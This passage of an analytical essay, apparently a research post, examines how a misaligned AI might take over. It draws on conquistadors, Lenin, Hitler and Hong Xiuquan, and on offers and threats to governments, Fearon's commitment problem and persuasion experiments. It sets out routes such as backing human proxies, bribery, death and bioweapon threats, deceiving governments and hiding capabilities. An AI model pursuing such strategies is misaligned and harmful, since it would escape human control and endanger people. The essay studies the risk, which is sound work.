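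Unlike the conquerors, an AI would have no home state. Kokotajlo compares the conquerors to non-state groups that defeated states, which fits Cortés in 1519 better than the others. Pizarro raised his own money but had a royal licence, Albuquerque was the king's governor, and the Royal Navy had helped Clive recover Calcutta. Even Cortés got an audience with Montezuma partly because he claimed to speak for a powerful king. After a victory, ships kept bringing soldiers, officials and settlers until the newcomers no longer depended on their local allies. An AI might eventually stop depending on its human allies in a similar way, by adding more copies of itself and more robots.

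Finally, the Aztecs and Incas had never met anyone like their invaders. Atahualpa walked into Pizarro's ambush knowing nothing of what had happened to Montezuma. The Dutch, by contrast, had warned the Japanese government before an American fleet came in 1853 to force Japan to open its ports. Japan had to sign unfavourable treaties but kept its independence. People today have read decades of warnings about AI, as well as accounts of the conquistadors, but they may still misjudge a particular system's abilities or goals.

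Defenders may learn how to fight an invader too late. By 1536 Manco Inca's commanders had worked out how to trap Spanish cavalry in narrow mountain passes, but the Spaniards already held Cusco and had local allies to help them defend it.

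## How have political outsiders taken control of states?

Vladimir Lenin, Adolf Hitler and Hong Xiuquan, who led a vast rebellion in nineteenth-century China, each began with a small following in his own country and ended up ruling millions of people. They did so without the better weapons that the conquerors had brought from abroad. An AI that wanted a government on its side could look for someone like them and help that person gain power, so it matters how these three men did it.

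### Lenin and the Petrograd garrison

In January 1917 Lenin, in exile in Zurich, told a meeting of young socialists that his generation might not live to see the coming revolution. Within two months, strikes and an army mutiny in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, brought down the tsar. Lenin's party, the Bolsheviks, had only 24,000 members according to History Hit's *How Did the Bolsheviks Come to Power?*, and many Russians had never heard of it. The Socialist Revolutionaries, whom most peasants preferred, had about a million members at their height.

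A Provisional Government took over, but it shared power in the city with the Petrograd Soviet, a council elected by workers and soldiers. The police had collapsed, so the government depended on the garrison to keep order. *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power* puts the garrison at 215,000 to 300,000 soldiers. Most were poorly trained wartime recruits, and many had already been to the front and didn't want to go back. The Soviet told them to ignore any military order from the government that conflicted with the Soviet's orders.

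All the large parties courted the soldiers, but the Bolsheviks worked hardest. They set up party cells inside regiments, opened a soldiers' club and published a soldiers' newspaper with a circulation of 50,000, half of it in the garrison. The paper called for immediate peace and attacked every attempt to send Petrograd's soldiers to the front. Most of its readers probably already wanted to avoid the fighting, and they learned from the paper which party promised to keep them out of it.

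These soldiers nearly ruined the party in July. The First Machine Gun Regiment received new orders to send men to the front and revolted before Lenin thought the time was right. Smith, in *Year One in Petrograd*, credits the historian Alexander Rabinowitch with proving that lower levels of the party were behind the revolt and that Lenin hadn't planned it. At the revolt's height, almost no soldiers would defend the government. Then news came that loyal troops were on their way, and officials released documents that seemed to show Lenin was a German agent. Regiments that had stayed neutral now joined the government, as we would expect from Singh's account of coups. The government closed the newspaper, arrested many of the party's organisers in the garrison and planned to remove 100,000 unreliable soldiers, while Lenin went into hiding.

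Another crisis rescued the Bolsheviks. In late August General Lavr Kornilov, the army's commander, sent troops towards Petrograd, and Alexander Kerensky, the head of the government, needed the Bolsheviks and armed workers to help stop them. The party was also still growing. In a report reproduced by Project 1917, a collection of documents from that year, the Bolshevik organiser Yakov Sverdlov counted 80,000 members in April and 200,000 a few months later, including about 41,000 in Petrograd. Macmillan's *Trotsky and the Seizure of Power*, a textbook extract, gives a rise from 50,000 to 240,000 over the summer. The exact numbers are doubtful, but membership clearly multiplied within half a year.

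By October the Bolsheviks had a narrow majority in the Petrograd Soviet. Leon Trotsky persuaded it to create a military committee, led by him, by describing German and counter-revolutionary plots. Macmillan's textbook calls the picture he gave "vivid but untruthful". The Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia records that the party's Central Committee voted 10 to 2 for an armed revolt and that the Red Guards, a workers' militia, had more than 20,000 members. The garrison had perhaps 150,000 soldiers, but most stayed in their barracks, so a fairly small force took the capital with few deaths.

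Historians disagree about how the Bolsheviks took power. Jacobin's *How the Bolsheviks Won* (2017) contrasts the Soviet view, in which a disciplined party led a popular uprising, with the common Western view that a small conspiracy carried out a coup. Rabinowitch, in *The Bolsheviks Come to Power*, describes a fairly open and argumentative party that won because it responded to the public mood. His account fits the party's growth in Petrograd better than either older view. Nationally, however, the Bolsheviks got only about a quarter of the vote in November's election for a Constituent Assembly, well behind the Socialist Revolutionaries. They closed the assembly after its first session and had to win a civil war to stay in power.

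### Hitler and the men who hired him

Hitler first attended a meeting of the German Workers' Party in Munich in September 1919, presumably on the orders of the local army command, according to Hoser's *Nationalsozialistische Deutsche Arbeiterpartei*. The party had 195 members at the end of that year. It soon renamed itself the National Socialist German Workers' Party, and Hitler became its most popular speaker. When he resigned in July 1921 over a proposed merger, the other leaders gave him dictatorial powers to get him back. A few rich patrons, including a piano manufacturer's wife, gave money. DÖW's *The NSDAP in Germany*, a chronicle by an Austrian research archive, puts membership at about 6,000 in January 1922 and 55,000 in November 1923, when hyperinflation was at its worst.

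That month Hitler tried to seize power by force. Ziegler's *Beer Hall Putsch (Hitlerputsch), 8-9 November 1923* describes how Hitler burst into a political meeting in a Munich beer hall and made the three men who controlled Bavaria's administration, police and army promise at gunpoint to join him. His allies let the three go, apparently trusting their word, and by the early hours the three had turned against him. The next day the state police stopped a march of about 2,000 rebels by opening fire. Hitler had friends in the Bavarian government and courts, which helps explain why he served only about a year of a five-year sentence, but the men who commanded the police and army didn't support him.

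Hitler decided to seek office legally, but in the national election of May 1928 the Nazi Party got less than 3% of the vote. German History in Documents and Images' *NSDAP Membership 1929-1945* gives it about 100,000 members in 1929. Then the Depression came, and by early 1932 about six million Germans were unemployed. The party's vote rose to 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932.

Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, found that Hitler's speeches had a negligible effect on the Nazi vote in all the parliamentary elections they studied. They collected data on 455 public appearances between 1927 and 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. They compared the change in the Nazi vote in places he visited with the change in similar places he didn't, leaving out neighbouring areas because people there might have travelled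 to hear him. The speeches did help in the presidential runoff of April 1932, which Hitler lost to Paul von Hindenburg after a very short campaign in which Hindenburg made no appearances. IFLScience reports the gain as one or two percentage points in the areas where Hitler held rallies.

This method measures only what a visit added locally, not how the party would have done with a dull leader or how far newspaper reports of the speeches affected the whole country. But if the most famous demagogue of the century gained so little from appearing in person, a persuasive speaker can't account for most of the party's rise from 3% to 37%.

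By November 1932 the Nazi vote had fallen to 33.1%. President Hindenburg, who had the power to appoint a chancellor, disliked Hitler and had already refused him the post. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, and a few other conservatives persuaded Hindenburg to change his mind. Papen expected to control the new government, which would include only two Nazis besides Hitler, and is said to have boasted that they had hired him. The historian Henry Ashby Turner argues in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996) that Hitler could easily have been kept out of office if a handful of men had decided differently. The last step, Hitler's appointment on 30 January 1933, thus required persuading one man, who was 85. Within two months Hitler could make laws without parliament, and Papen had almost no influence.

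### Hong Xiuquan's heavenly kingdom

Hong Xiuquan was a village schoolteacher in southern China who repeatedly failed the examinations that led to a government career. After failing in 1837, he fell ill and had visions of a bearded old man who ordered him to destroy demons. Six years later he read a Protestant pamphlet and concluded that the old man was God and that he himself was the younger brother of Jesus. Jonathan Spence tells the story in *God's Chinese Son* (1996).

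Hong had no money or official position, and his first converts were relatives and friends. One of them, Feng Yunshan, built the God Worshipping Society among poor farmers, miners and charcoal burners in the hills of Guangxi province. When Hong rejoined him in 1847, the society had about 2,000 members. Famine, banditry and feuds between local communities were making life dangerous, and the society offered protection as well as salvation. By 1850 it had perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 members, including a few wealthy families who brought money and armed relatives.

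Government troops tried to suppress the society, and it openly revolted in January 1851 as the Taiping Heavenly Kingdom. In March 1853 a Taiping army of several hundred thousand took Nanjing, one of China's greatest cities. Hong ruled from there for eleven years and at times controlled territory with tens of millions of people.

Hong relied more than the other two leaders on changing what people believed, and his own beliefs lost him the support he needed to go further. The Taipings attacked Confucian temples and teaching, which turned most educated landowners against them. As the historian Philip Kuhn explains in *Rebellion and Its Enemies in Late Imperial China* (1970), these local elites organised militias when the regular army failed, and the scholar Zeng Guofan built a much larger force on the same foundations. The Taipings' religion also made the movement hard to lead. Yang Xiuqing,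 a former charcoal burner, spoke in trances as God the Father, and even Hong had to obey him. In 1856 rival leaders killed Yang and thousands of his followers. Hong died in June 1864, and Zeng's army took Nanjing a few weeks later. The war killed at least 20 million people.

### Backing many candidates

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses such careers to argue that a superintelligent AI should be able to help a person take over a nation, since people have done it before. The AI could back many human proxies, accept that most would fail, and put more effort into those who advanced. The post offers this route to show how little superhuman persuasion would be needed, and says there are probably much faster ones.

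The argument doesn't require the AI to be a better speaker than Hitler, because it could also help a candidate by advising on strategy, helping with organising, or introducing one ally to another. One reader of the post suggested that talented people attached to the same AI might come to trust each other through it and act as a team. Feng did something like this for Hong, and at first it mattered more than Hong's preaching.

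The author developed the argument in a debate with a friend, who thought that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient stock market, bargains disappear because traders notice them. Likewise, any easy way to gain power should attract rivals who copy it and authorities who block it. A flaw in software remains until somebody repairs it, but people notice when something strange is going on and change their behaviour.

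The authorities reacted in all three cases, often effectively. Prussia banned the Nazi party in 1922, and by the autumn of 1923 every other German state except Bavaria had followed. In 1925 Bavaria banned Hitler from speaking in public, and attendance at party meetings fell markedly. But the Bavarian government lifted the ban two years later, after poor election results convinced officials that he was no longer a threat. Kerensky accepted the Bolsheviks' help less than two months after arresting their organisers. Resistance weakened once the danger seemed to have passed. An AI could wait for the same thing to happen.

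An AI's proxies would also face rivals with AIs of their own. A reader of the post thought that if AI made everybody more persuasive, more people would compete for power, and power might be spread more evenly. An AI could prevent this only if it was well ahead of other AIs and gave its best help only to its own proxies.

### Crises that nobody planned

Lenin needed the First World War, Hitler needed the Depression, and Hong needed the disorder in Guangxi. None of them caused the crisis that helped him. If such opportunities arise mostly by luck, an AI couldn't reliably bring a proxy to power.

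The post's answer is that an AI could wait for an opportunity, as Lenin did. But Lenin had led his faction for fourteen years by 1917, while developers often replace an AI model within a year or two. Waiting would be practical only for an AI that had already escaped replacement or could trust its successors to continue the plan.

An AI could also try to cause a crisis. The post points out that much of Leninism is advice on how to do this, and that AI may bring upheaval anyway, for example by putting many people out of work. That is plausible, though voters who had lost their jobs to AI would probably turn on a candidate if they learned that an AI was behind the campaign. Even a crisis, a plan and a powerful backer may not be enough. In October 1923, during the same hyperinflation that Hitler tried to exploit, the Soviet leadership planned a communist revolution in Germany. The German government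 removed the left-wing administrations in Saxony and Thuringia that the plan depended on, and crushed an uprising in Hamburg within days.

The other reply is that dictators are unusually likely to have openly wanted power and schemed for it. Lenin and Hitler, for example, wrote about their plans years in advance. This suggests that deliberate effort helps, since hardly anyone becomes a dictator without trying. But to show that skilful scheming explains who succeeds, we would also have to look at the ambitious schemers who failed, who may have been just as determined.

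Hitler's own account of his plans is also unreliable. Phelps (1963), in *Hitler als Parteiredner im Jahre 1920*, says the chapters of *Mein Kampf* about the party's beginnings are heavily stylised and show a wise Providence leading Hitler from triumph to triumph. Hoser thinks that in those years Hitler saw himself mainly as a propagandist and not yet as Germany's future leader.

### Could a dictator deliver what an AI wants?

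Even dictators have to accommodate other people. In 1921, after peasant revolts and a sailors' mutiny, Lenin allowed private trade again. In 1934, Hitler had the leaders of his own stormtroopers murdered, partly to reassure the army. A sceptic could argue that these men never fully took over, so a proxy in the same position couldn't give an AI full control.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* answers that these dictators had enough power for an AI's purposes, since they could order the construction of whatever their armies needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. The reply is convincing about construction, because a dictator who could build nuclear weapons could also build data centres and robot factories, and no general or party boss would have an obvious reason to object.

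But ruling one country falls far short of world takeover. Hitler ruled for twelve years before foreign armies destroyed his regime. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb 32 years after the revolution and four years after the United States tested its own. An AI with one dictator's support would still face the other states, and would need to become self-sufficient before they stopped it or the dictator changed his mind.

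The dictator might well change his mind, because once in power he may no longer need whoever helped him get it. Papen thought of Hitler as his proxy. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for AI, lists many hired forces that turned on their employers, including the Praetorian Guard, which murdered a Roman emperor and auctioned his throne. The essay uses these cases to warn against relying on AI, but an AI would have the same problem if it relied on a human proxy who commanded the police and could have its servers switched off.

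### Counting the failures

The same essay cites the Bolsheviks' seizure of Petrograd as proof that a small, disciplined group can displace a larger but divided elite. The essay selects cases in which something had gone badly wrong, so it can't show how often such groups fail.

Ziegler's article mentions at least eight revolts and attempted coups in Germany between 1919 and 1923, by communists and by the far right, none of which led to lasting power. Hitler led one of them, and a historian writing in 1925 would have had no strong reason to single him out as the one who would later take power.

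An AI that strictly followed the advice to put more effort into proxies who advance would have dropped both Lenin and Hitler shortly before they succeeded. Lenin was in hiding in July 1917, and in 1928 Hitler led a fringe party that had just done badly in an election. If the AI kept supporting people after such setbacks, it would have to support a great many who never recovered.

How well a portfolio works depends mainly on how often serious attempts succeed, and nobody has a good count of attempts. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI backed 100 proxies whose chances were independent. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). It would be about 63% if one in 100 succeeded, and about 1% if one in 10,000 did.

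### Why the attempts aren't independent

Proxies in one country would depend on the same crisis and compete for the same supporters and the same office. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe crisis, each proxy has a 1% chance of success if it comes, and nobody can succeed without it. Each proxy then has a 1 in 1,000 chance overall. If those chances were independent, 100 proxies would have about a 10% chance of at least one success. Because they all fail when there is no crisis, the chance is only about 6%. Even thousands of proxies couldn't raise it above 10%, the chance of the crisis itself.

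Attempts in different countries would be closer to independent, so an AI might do better with one proxy in each of 100 countries. But most of those countries have no advanced chip factories and few large data centres.

Every proxy could also expose the AI by talking, getting caught, or leaving a money trail. Suppose an AI backs proxies one after another, each with a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of exposing it, and that exposure ends the campaign. Exposure is then ten times as likely as success to come first. With 100 proxies, the AI's chance of success would be about 6%, and adding more could never raise it above about 9%.

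Germany's support for its enemies' revolutionaries in the First World War may be the closest historical example of backing a portfolio of political outsiders. German officials sent rifles to Irish rebels, but the British had been reading German cables and intercepted the ship. Germany also helped Indian revolutionaries, but an informer told the police about their plans for an army mutiny. In April 1917, German officials let Lenin cross Germany by train on his way home from Zurich. Historians dispute how much German money the Bolsheviks received and what difference it made.

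Germany gained enormously from this policy. After Lenin took power, his government left the war in March 1918 and gave up huge territories to Germany. But the German connection had made it harder for the Bolsheviks to win over soldiers in the spring of 1917, and the documents about it helped turn the garrison against them that July. Lenin made peace because he needed it to survive, and he felt no loyalty to the Kaiser. Five years later, his party was planning a revolution in Germany.

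### People who are already close to power

An AI could improve its odds by choosing people who start closer to power. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them succeeded. Coup leaders are usually officers or officials who already have some control over soldiers or the government. A general is therefore a far better prospect than a failed examination candidate, although he is also watched more closely.

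*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests starting with the heads of AI companies, who already control systems that write much of the world's software and talk to almost a billion people. It predicts that they would be unusually easy to convince, because they tend to believe that AI will turn out well and to be fond of what they have made. One conversation with them might achieve more than years of backing unknown politicians. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems have already out-persuaded expert humans in text.

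But a chief executive has a board, employees who understand the technology, and rivals with a motive to find out if an AI was giving the orders. People who already have power also need less help than Lenin or Hong did. The AI would have to find something they still wanted or were afraid of losing.

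## What could an AI offer or threaten to win help?

A chief executive who distrusts an AI might still accept its help or give in to its threats. Offers and threats work without changing what people value or who they want in power. The person only has to believe that the AI will do what it promises or threatens. That belief can be hard to create, because nobody can sue an escaped AI for breaking its word.

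### Paying and threatening individuals

Small payments require little trust, since a courier who gets half the fee in advance risks losing only the other half. AI agents already hire people for minor errands. In his interview with Patel, Carl Shulman suggested that an AI with strong hacking skills could steal the money, as the North Korean government does, and hire people without telling them what the work was for. Patel doubted this would be easy, because somebody has to open the bank accounts and there are many delays and regulations. Shulman replied that tens of billions of stolen dollars wouldn't pay for "a nation-scale military", and that he had less conspicuous jobs in mind. For those jobs, $10 billion would hire 100,000 people for a year at $100,000 each.

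For larger requests, the AI also has to trust the person. An engineer paid to give an AI access to a data centre could keep the money and call the police. The AI couldn't go to court, while the authorities could offer the engineer a reward and a legally binding promise of immunity. The AI could pay only after the work was done, but then the engineer would have to trust the AI.

Shulman also thinks that an AI that had broken into enough computers could find out where particular leaders were and threaten to have them killed that day. Such a threat works only if the victim believes that refusing will bring harm and that obeying will prevent it. Suppose obeying would do an official 30 units of harm and the threatened attack would do 100. If the official expects to be safe after obeying but sees a 60% chance of attack after refusing, refusing has an expected harm of 60, so obeying is better. If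 the official instead sees a 40% chance of attack even after obeying, obeying has an expected harm of 70 (30 + 40), so refusing is better. In the first case, refusing would also be better if bodyguards cut the 60% risk to 20%.

### Offers to countries that are falling behind

Shulman's main argument about bargaining concerns states. He applies it to AIs that try to take over early, while they still need people to build and shelter their hardware.

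An AI could offer its own abilities in exchange for help. Shulman thinks the intellectual property in a very advanced AI might be worth as much as the planet. If the United States and its allies were ahead in AI, an AI that had escaped from one of their companies could offer the leaders of North Korea, Russia or China the technology to catch up, in exchange for land, equipment and labour. A country that expects its rivals to gain overwhelming military superiority might accept because it already faces a bad future, much as Tlaxcala did when it allied with Cortés.

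The AI could also tell each government that if it refused the offer, another would accept. A leader who believed this would expect the AI to get its factories anyway, and might prefer to have them in his own country.

Shulman adds threats to these offers. If an AI had a biological weapon that could kill most people, governments would have to treat it like a nuclear power, and they might hesitate to bomb its servers. The AI could also promise to spare those who surrendered. Patel asked whether a government might prefer losing most of its population to losing all its power to the AI. Shulman answered that the government would be choosing between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that the AI might keep. He doesn't think this threat alone would be enough for a takeover, but it could give the AI time to build.

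An AI that negotiated better than any human and knew many of a government's secrets might therefore make that government an offer and a threat together. Shulman thinks it plausible that human factions, each pursuing its own interests, would then do much of the work of subjugating humanity.

### Would any government be so foolish?

Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. He hoped that even China or Russia would turn down such a "faustian bargain", though he could imagine an AI getting help by posing as a human group, such as Japanese gangsters who wanted a server farm. A government deceived this way would help unknowingly, so it would never have to decide whether to trust an AI.

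Shulman said the AI would have plenty of arguments for winning a government's help. It could point out that it had never elected the officials who claimed authority over it, that it had nothing against humanity, and that treating its allies well afterwards would require little of it. If one government still refused, the AI could try another or go back to threats.

This explains why an AI's offer might tempt a government, but gives the government little reason to believe the AI would keep its promise. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, accepts that economic growth could mean satisfying people takes only a small share of resources. But an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them still loses something with every resource it leaves them, so it would rather break even a promise that takes few resources to keep.

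Patel cited Lyndon Johnson as an example of how persuasive a skilled politician can be. For decades, Johnson convinced segregationists that he was on their side and that making him president was their cause's only hope. They promoted and funded him, and as president he signed the Civil Rights Act. Because these segregationists were shrewd, the example supports Shulman's view that a good negotiator can win over powerful allies. It also illustrates the risk of helping someone into a position from which you can't remove them.

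### Why trust a party that will soon be stronger?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states fight when war is costly and both sides would do better to settle beforehand. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Even if there is a deal that both sides prefer to war, they may be unable to agree to it if one of them would later have a reason to break it and nobody could enforce it. He gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise, and meeting repeatedly doesn't help because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

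The problem also arises when one side is growing stronger. Suppose people and an AI both want a resource that yields 100 a year for ten years. If they fight now, people have a 70% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 100 by fighting. People can expect 600 from fighting (70% of 1,000, minus 100) and the AI can expect 200. Both would do better with a deal that gave people 70 a year and the AI 30, for totals of 700 and 300.

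But suppose the AI will be much stronger next year, and people's chance of winning will fall to 10%. Fighting for the remaining 900 would then be worth −10 to them, so the AI could keep everything and they would have to accept it. People should therefore fight now, even though both sides would prefer the deal. Fearon stresses that a declining state can fight because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

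Robert Powell (2006) argues that the commitment problems Fearon describes share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects such shifts between people and AIs, because AI capabilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes jump unexpectedly, and might grow faster if AIs improve themselves. He limits his argument to AIs of roughly human-level power. He thinks models of strategic conflict would be irrelevant to an AI dramatically stronger than us, just as they are to people who step on an anthill and don't bargain with the ants.

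The things an AI would ask for make the problem worse. Fearon describes how in 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use the advantage to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. A robot factory would similarly strengthen an AI, which would then need its ally less and have less to fear from it.

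In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people will give them no more than it would lose if cooperation broke down. If an ally's workers account for 30% of the AI's output and the ally could destroy another 10%, the AI will give up at most 40% of its output. As robots replace the workers, that limit falls towards 10%. It falls further if the AI's output grows faster than the damage the ally can do.

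### Ways to make a promise believable

Shulman acknowledges that there would be "trust issues" and suggests that the AI could hand over some things whose benefits the ally could check immediately. A design for a better battery is useful to a country even if the AI never does anything else for it. But in the example of the ten-year resource, the AI can hand over at most 100 in the first year, and people could expect 600 by fighting. Some benefits are also hard to check. The ally's engineers can test a battery, but they might miss a flaw hidden in military software. And once a government has the battery design, it could keep it and report the AI.

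Breaking a deal into many small exchanges limits how much the AI or its human ally can lose at once. The AI has a reason to behave well as long as it wants the next exchange, and it may treat its first ally well to attract others. Both reasons disappear when it becomes self-sufficient. The ally might not anticipate this, because the AI has a reason to seem weaker than it is if it expects people to stop it once they know how capable it is.

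A rising power can also give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states sometimes offset their own gains by letting rivals take territory, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. An AI could likewise let its ally control the electricity supply to its servers. The ally would have to be sure that no copies of the AI were running elsewhere, and an AI planning a takeover would want to get out of this arrangement as soon as it could.

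Some researchers hope that software could make promises binding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe the actor will follow through, and gives the example of an AI that reliably erases any private information people show it. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that verifiably limit their own later choices, perhaps using a server that both sides trust. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) recommends smart contracts, programs that carry out agreed terms automatically.

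A smart contract could release digital money when a factory opened, but it couldn't make a robot army leave a country. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that people may find ways around such commitments. For example, if a commitment depends on changes to an agent's own weights, the user can escape it by shutting the agent down. A misaligned AI could similarly leave the promise with one copy of itself and act through another.

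Mohseni adds that any such commitment device has to bind a party that may later outthink whoever enforces it, so people should set it up while they still have leverage. The need for an enforcer is a problem for an AI negotiating in secret, because the most reliable enforcers are the courts and governments it is hiding from. Better commitment devices could also help an AI make threats, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that they could enable extortion.

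### Two states and one offer

An invented game shows how rivalry and trust interact. An AI makes the same offer to two states. If both refuse, each gets 10. If only one accepts, it gets 12 and the other, having fallen behind, gets 3. If both accept, each gets 4, because neither gains an advantage over the other and both have made the AI stronger. If the AI breaks its promise, a state that accepted gets 0. For simplicity, a state that refuses gets the same amount whether or not the AI betrays the other.

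| A state's choice | Other state refuses | Other state accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 10 | 3 |
| Accept, AI certain to keep its promise | 12 | 4 |
| Accept, 80% chance it keeps its promise | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Accept, 50% chance it keeps its promise | 6 | 2 |

If the AI is certain to keep its promises, each state does better by accepting, whatever the other does. Both accept and get 4, though they would have got 10 if both had refused. If there is a 50% chance that the AI will keep its promise, each state does better by refusing, however likely it thinks its rival is to accept. So Shulman's argument depends on the AI's credibility as well as on rivalry between states.

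Rivalry matters most at intermediate levels of trust. If both states put the chance that the AI can be trusted between 75% and about 83%, each should do whatever it expects the other to do, so the AI could succeed by convincing each that the other was about to accept. One trusting government might also be enough to lead both to accept. If one state puts the chance at 90%, it should accept whatever its rival does, and a rival that puts it at 80% should then accept too.

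Rivalry also lets the AI offer less. Mohseni shows that when an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, competition between them leaves each group with only what it would have had without a deal. In the game, a state that is sure its rival will accept expects only 3 if it refuses. An AI that needed just one ally could therefore offer slightly more than 3 instead of 12.

Threats can make up for a lack of trust. Suppose the AI also threatens to do damage worth 5 to any state that refuses. If the states believe the threat, refusing brings 5 if the other state refuses and −2 if it accepts. Accepting brings 6 or 2 in the same two cases, even with a 50% chance of betrayal, so each state should accept. But if the states think the AI will carry out the threat only half the time, refusing brings 7.5 or 0.5, and each should accept only if it expects the other to.

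The game leaves out what other countries might do. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk that a rival will attack before one of them succeeds. A state that let an AI build robot factories on its territory could provoke the same kind of attack, which makes the AI's offer less attractive.

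The game also treats each state as a single person. Fearon points out that leaders may benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer for it, and a bargain with an AI could likewise benefit leaders and harm the people they rule. This weakens Patel's objection, because a deal that was foolish for a country might still make sense for its ruler. For example, a dictator who expected rebels to kill him next week would lose little by accepting an offer he thought was probably a lie.

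## How persuasive could an AI become?

Persuasion, unlike an offer or a threat, has to change people's minds. Sceptics doubt that even an extremely intelligent speaker could do this as reliably as some takeover stories require.

### Arguments for a ceiling

In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking can study the cat and think of ways to tempt it, but if it doesn't want to go in, his intelligence won't help. Einstein could use force, but he would then be relying on his muscles, and the cat might do pretty well in the struggle. Cegłowski thinks an AI would start in Hawking's position because it would have to talk people into things. He also thinks it might understand us no better than we understand cats.

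*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, answers that people are easier to influence than cats because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. It takes only words to persuade, hire or blackmail a person. That seems right, and chatbots now talk so fluently that understanding us looks like a small obstacle for an AI. But people can also do things cats can't, such as warn each other about a manipulator.

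People can also refuse to act on an argument they can't answer. Cegłowski describes visitors in robes who make an apparently perfect case that a UFO is coming, when everything else about them suggests a cult. He cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man found one crank history after another convincing, noticed that they contradicted each other, and stopped trusting his own judgement about them. Someone with this habit could lose every argument with an AI and still refuse to do anything strange. But they would also reject good arguments for surprising conclusions, and the habit wouldn't protect them from requests that seem normal.

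In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's book, Ernest Davis doubts that greater intelligence must bring greater power, including the power to manipulate people. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom never made some of the claims Davis attributes to him, such as that a superintelligence would be virtually omnipotent, but Davis's doubt applies to weaker claims too. Davis also points out that a master manipulator would need to understand what people consider moral, since a speaker who seems amoral is at a great disadvantage. An AI would therefore have to make each request look decent, which is harder for some requests than for others.

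The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are hard to fool. His *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) reviews experiments in which people check a message against what they already believe and trust its source according to how competent and well-meaning it seems. He expects this on evolutionary grounds, because others would have exploited anyone who believed whatever they heard. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's later book, *Not Born Yesterday*, accepts that writers have greatly exaggerated human gullibility, but doubts his further claim that deception is rare and usually fails. Both could be partly right, since a scam can be very profitable even if it fails on nearly everyone.

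Natural selection may also have left little room for improvement in persuasion. People who could talk others into sharing food or forming alliances probably had more surviving children, and this competition lasted a very long time, so the best human persuaders might already be close to the limit. Cegłowski unintentionally gives a reply when he describes the case he is about to attack. Motorcycles can outrun cheetahs, but evolution had no direct way to produce them, so someone who had seen only animals might think that nothing could be faster than a cheetah. A human persuader has a limited memory, needs sleep and can hold only one serious conversation at a time. Our defences also evolved against other people and may work less well against a speaker without those limits.

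Election campaigns provide a large real-world test of whether people resist persuasion. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. In each, a campaign contacted some voters and left similar voters alone. Their best estimate is that letters, phone calls and visits have no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. Contact many months beforehand sometimes changed which candidate people said they preferred, but the change faded before election day. They argue that by then most voters have heard whatever they care to remember and can follow their party. Campaigns did have an effect in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on a party label.

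### What AI can already do in conversation

Experiments with chatbots have found much larger effects than this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes. The AI argued for one side, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, the AI moved them 9.4 points closer to its side than people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of chatting with GPT-4o remained.

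In the same experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion. If that trend continued, adding another 9.4 points would take roughly 800,000 times as much computing power. But training methods mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points. Combining the best model, instructions and training would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

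The next experiments compared AI with skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

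| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

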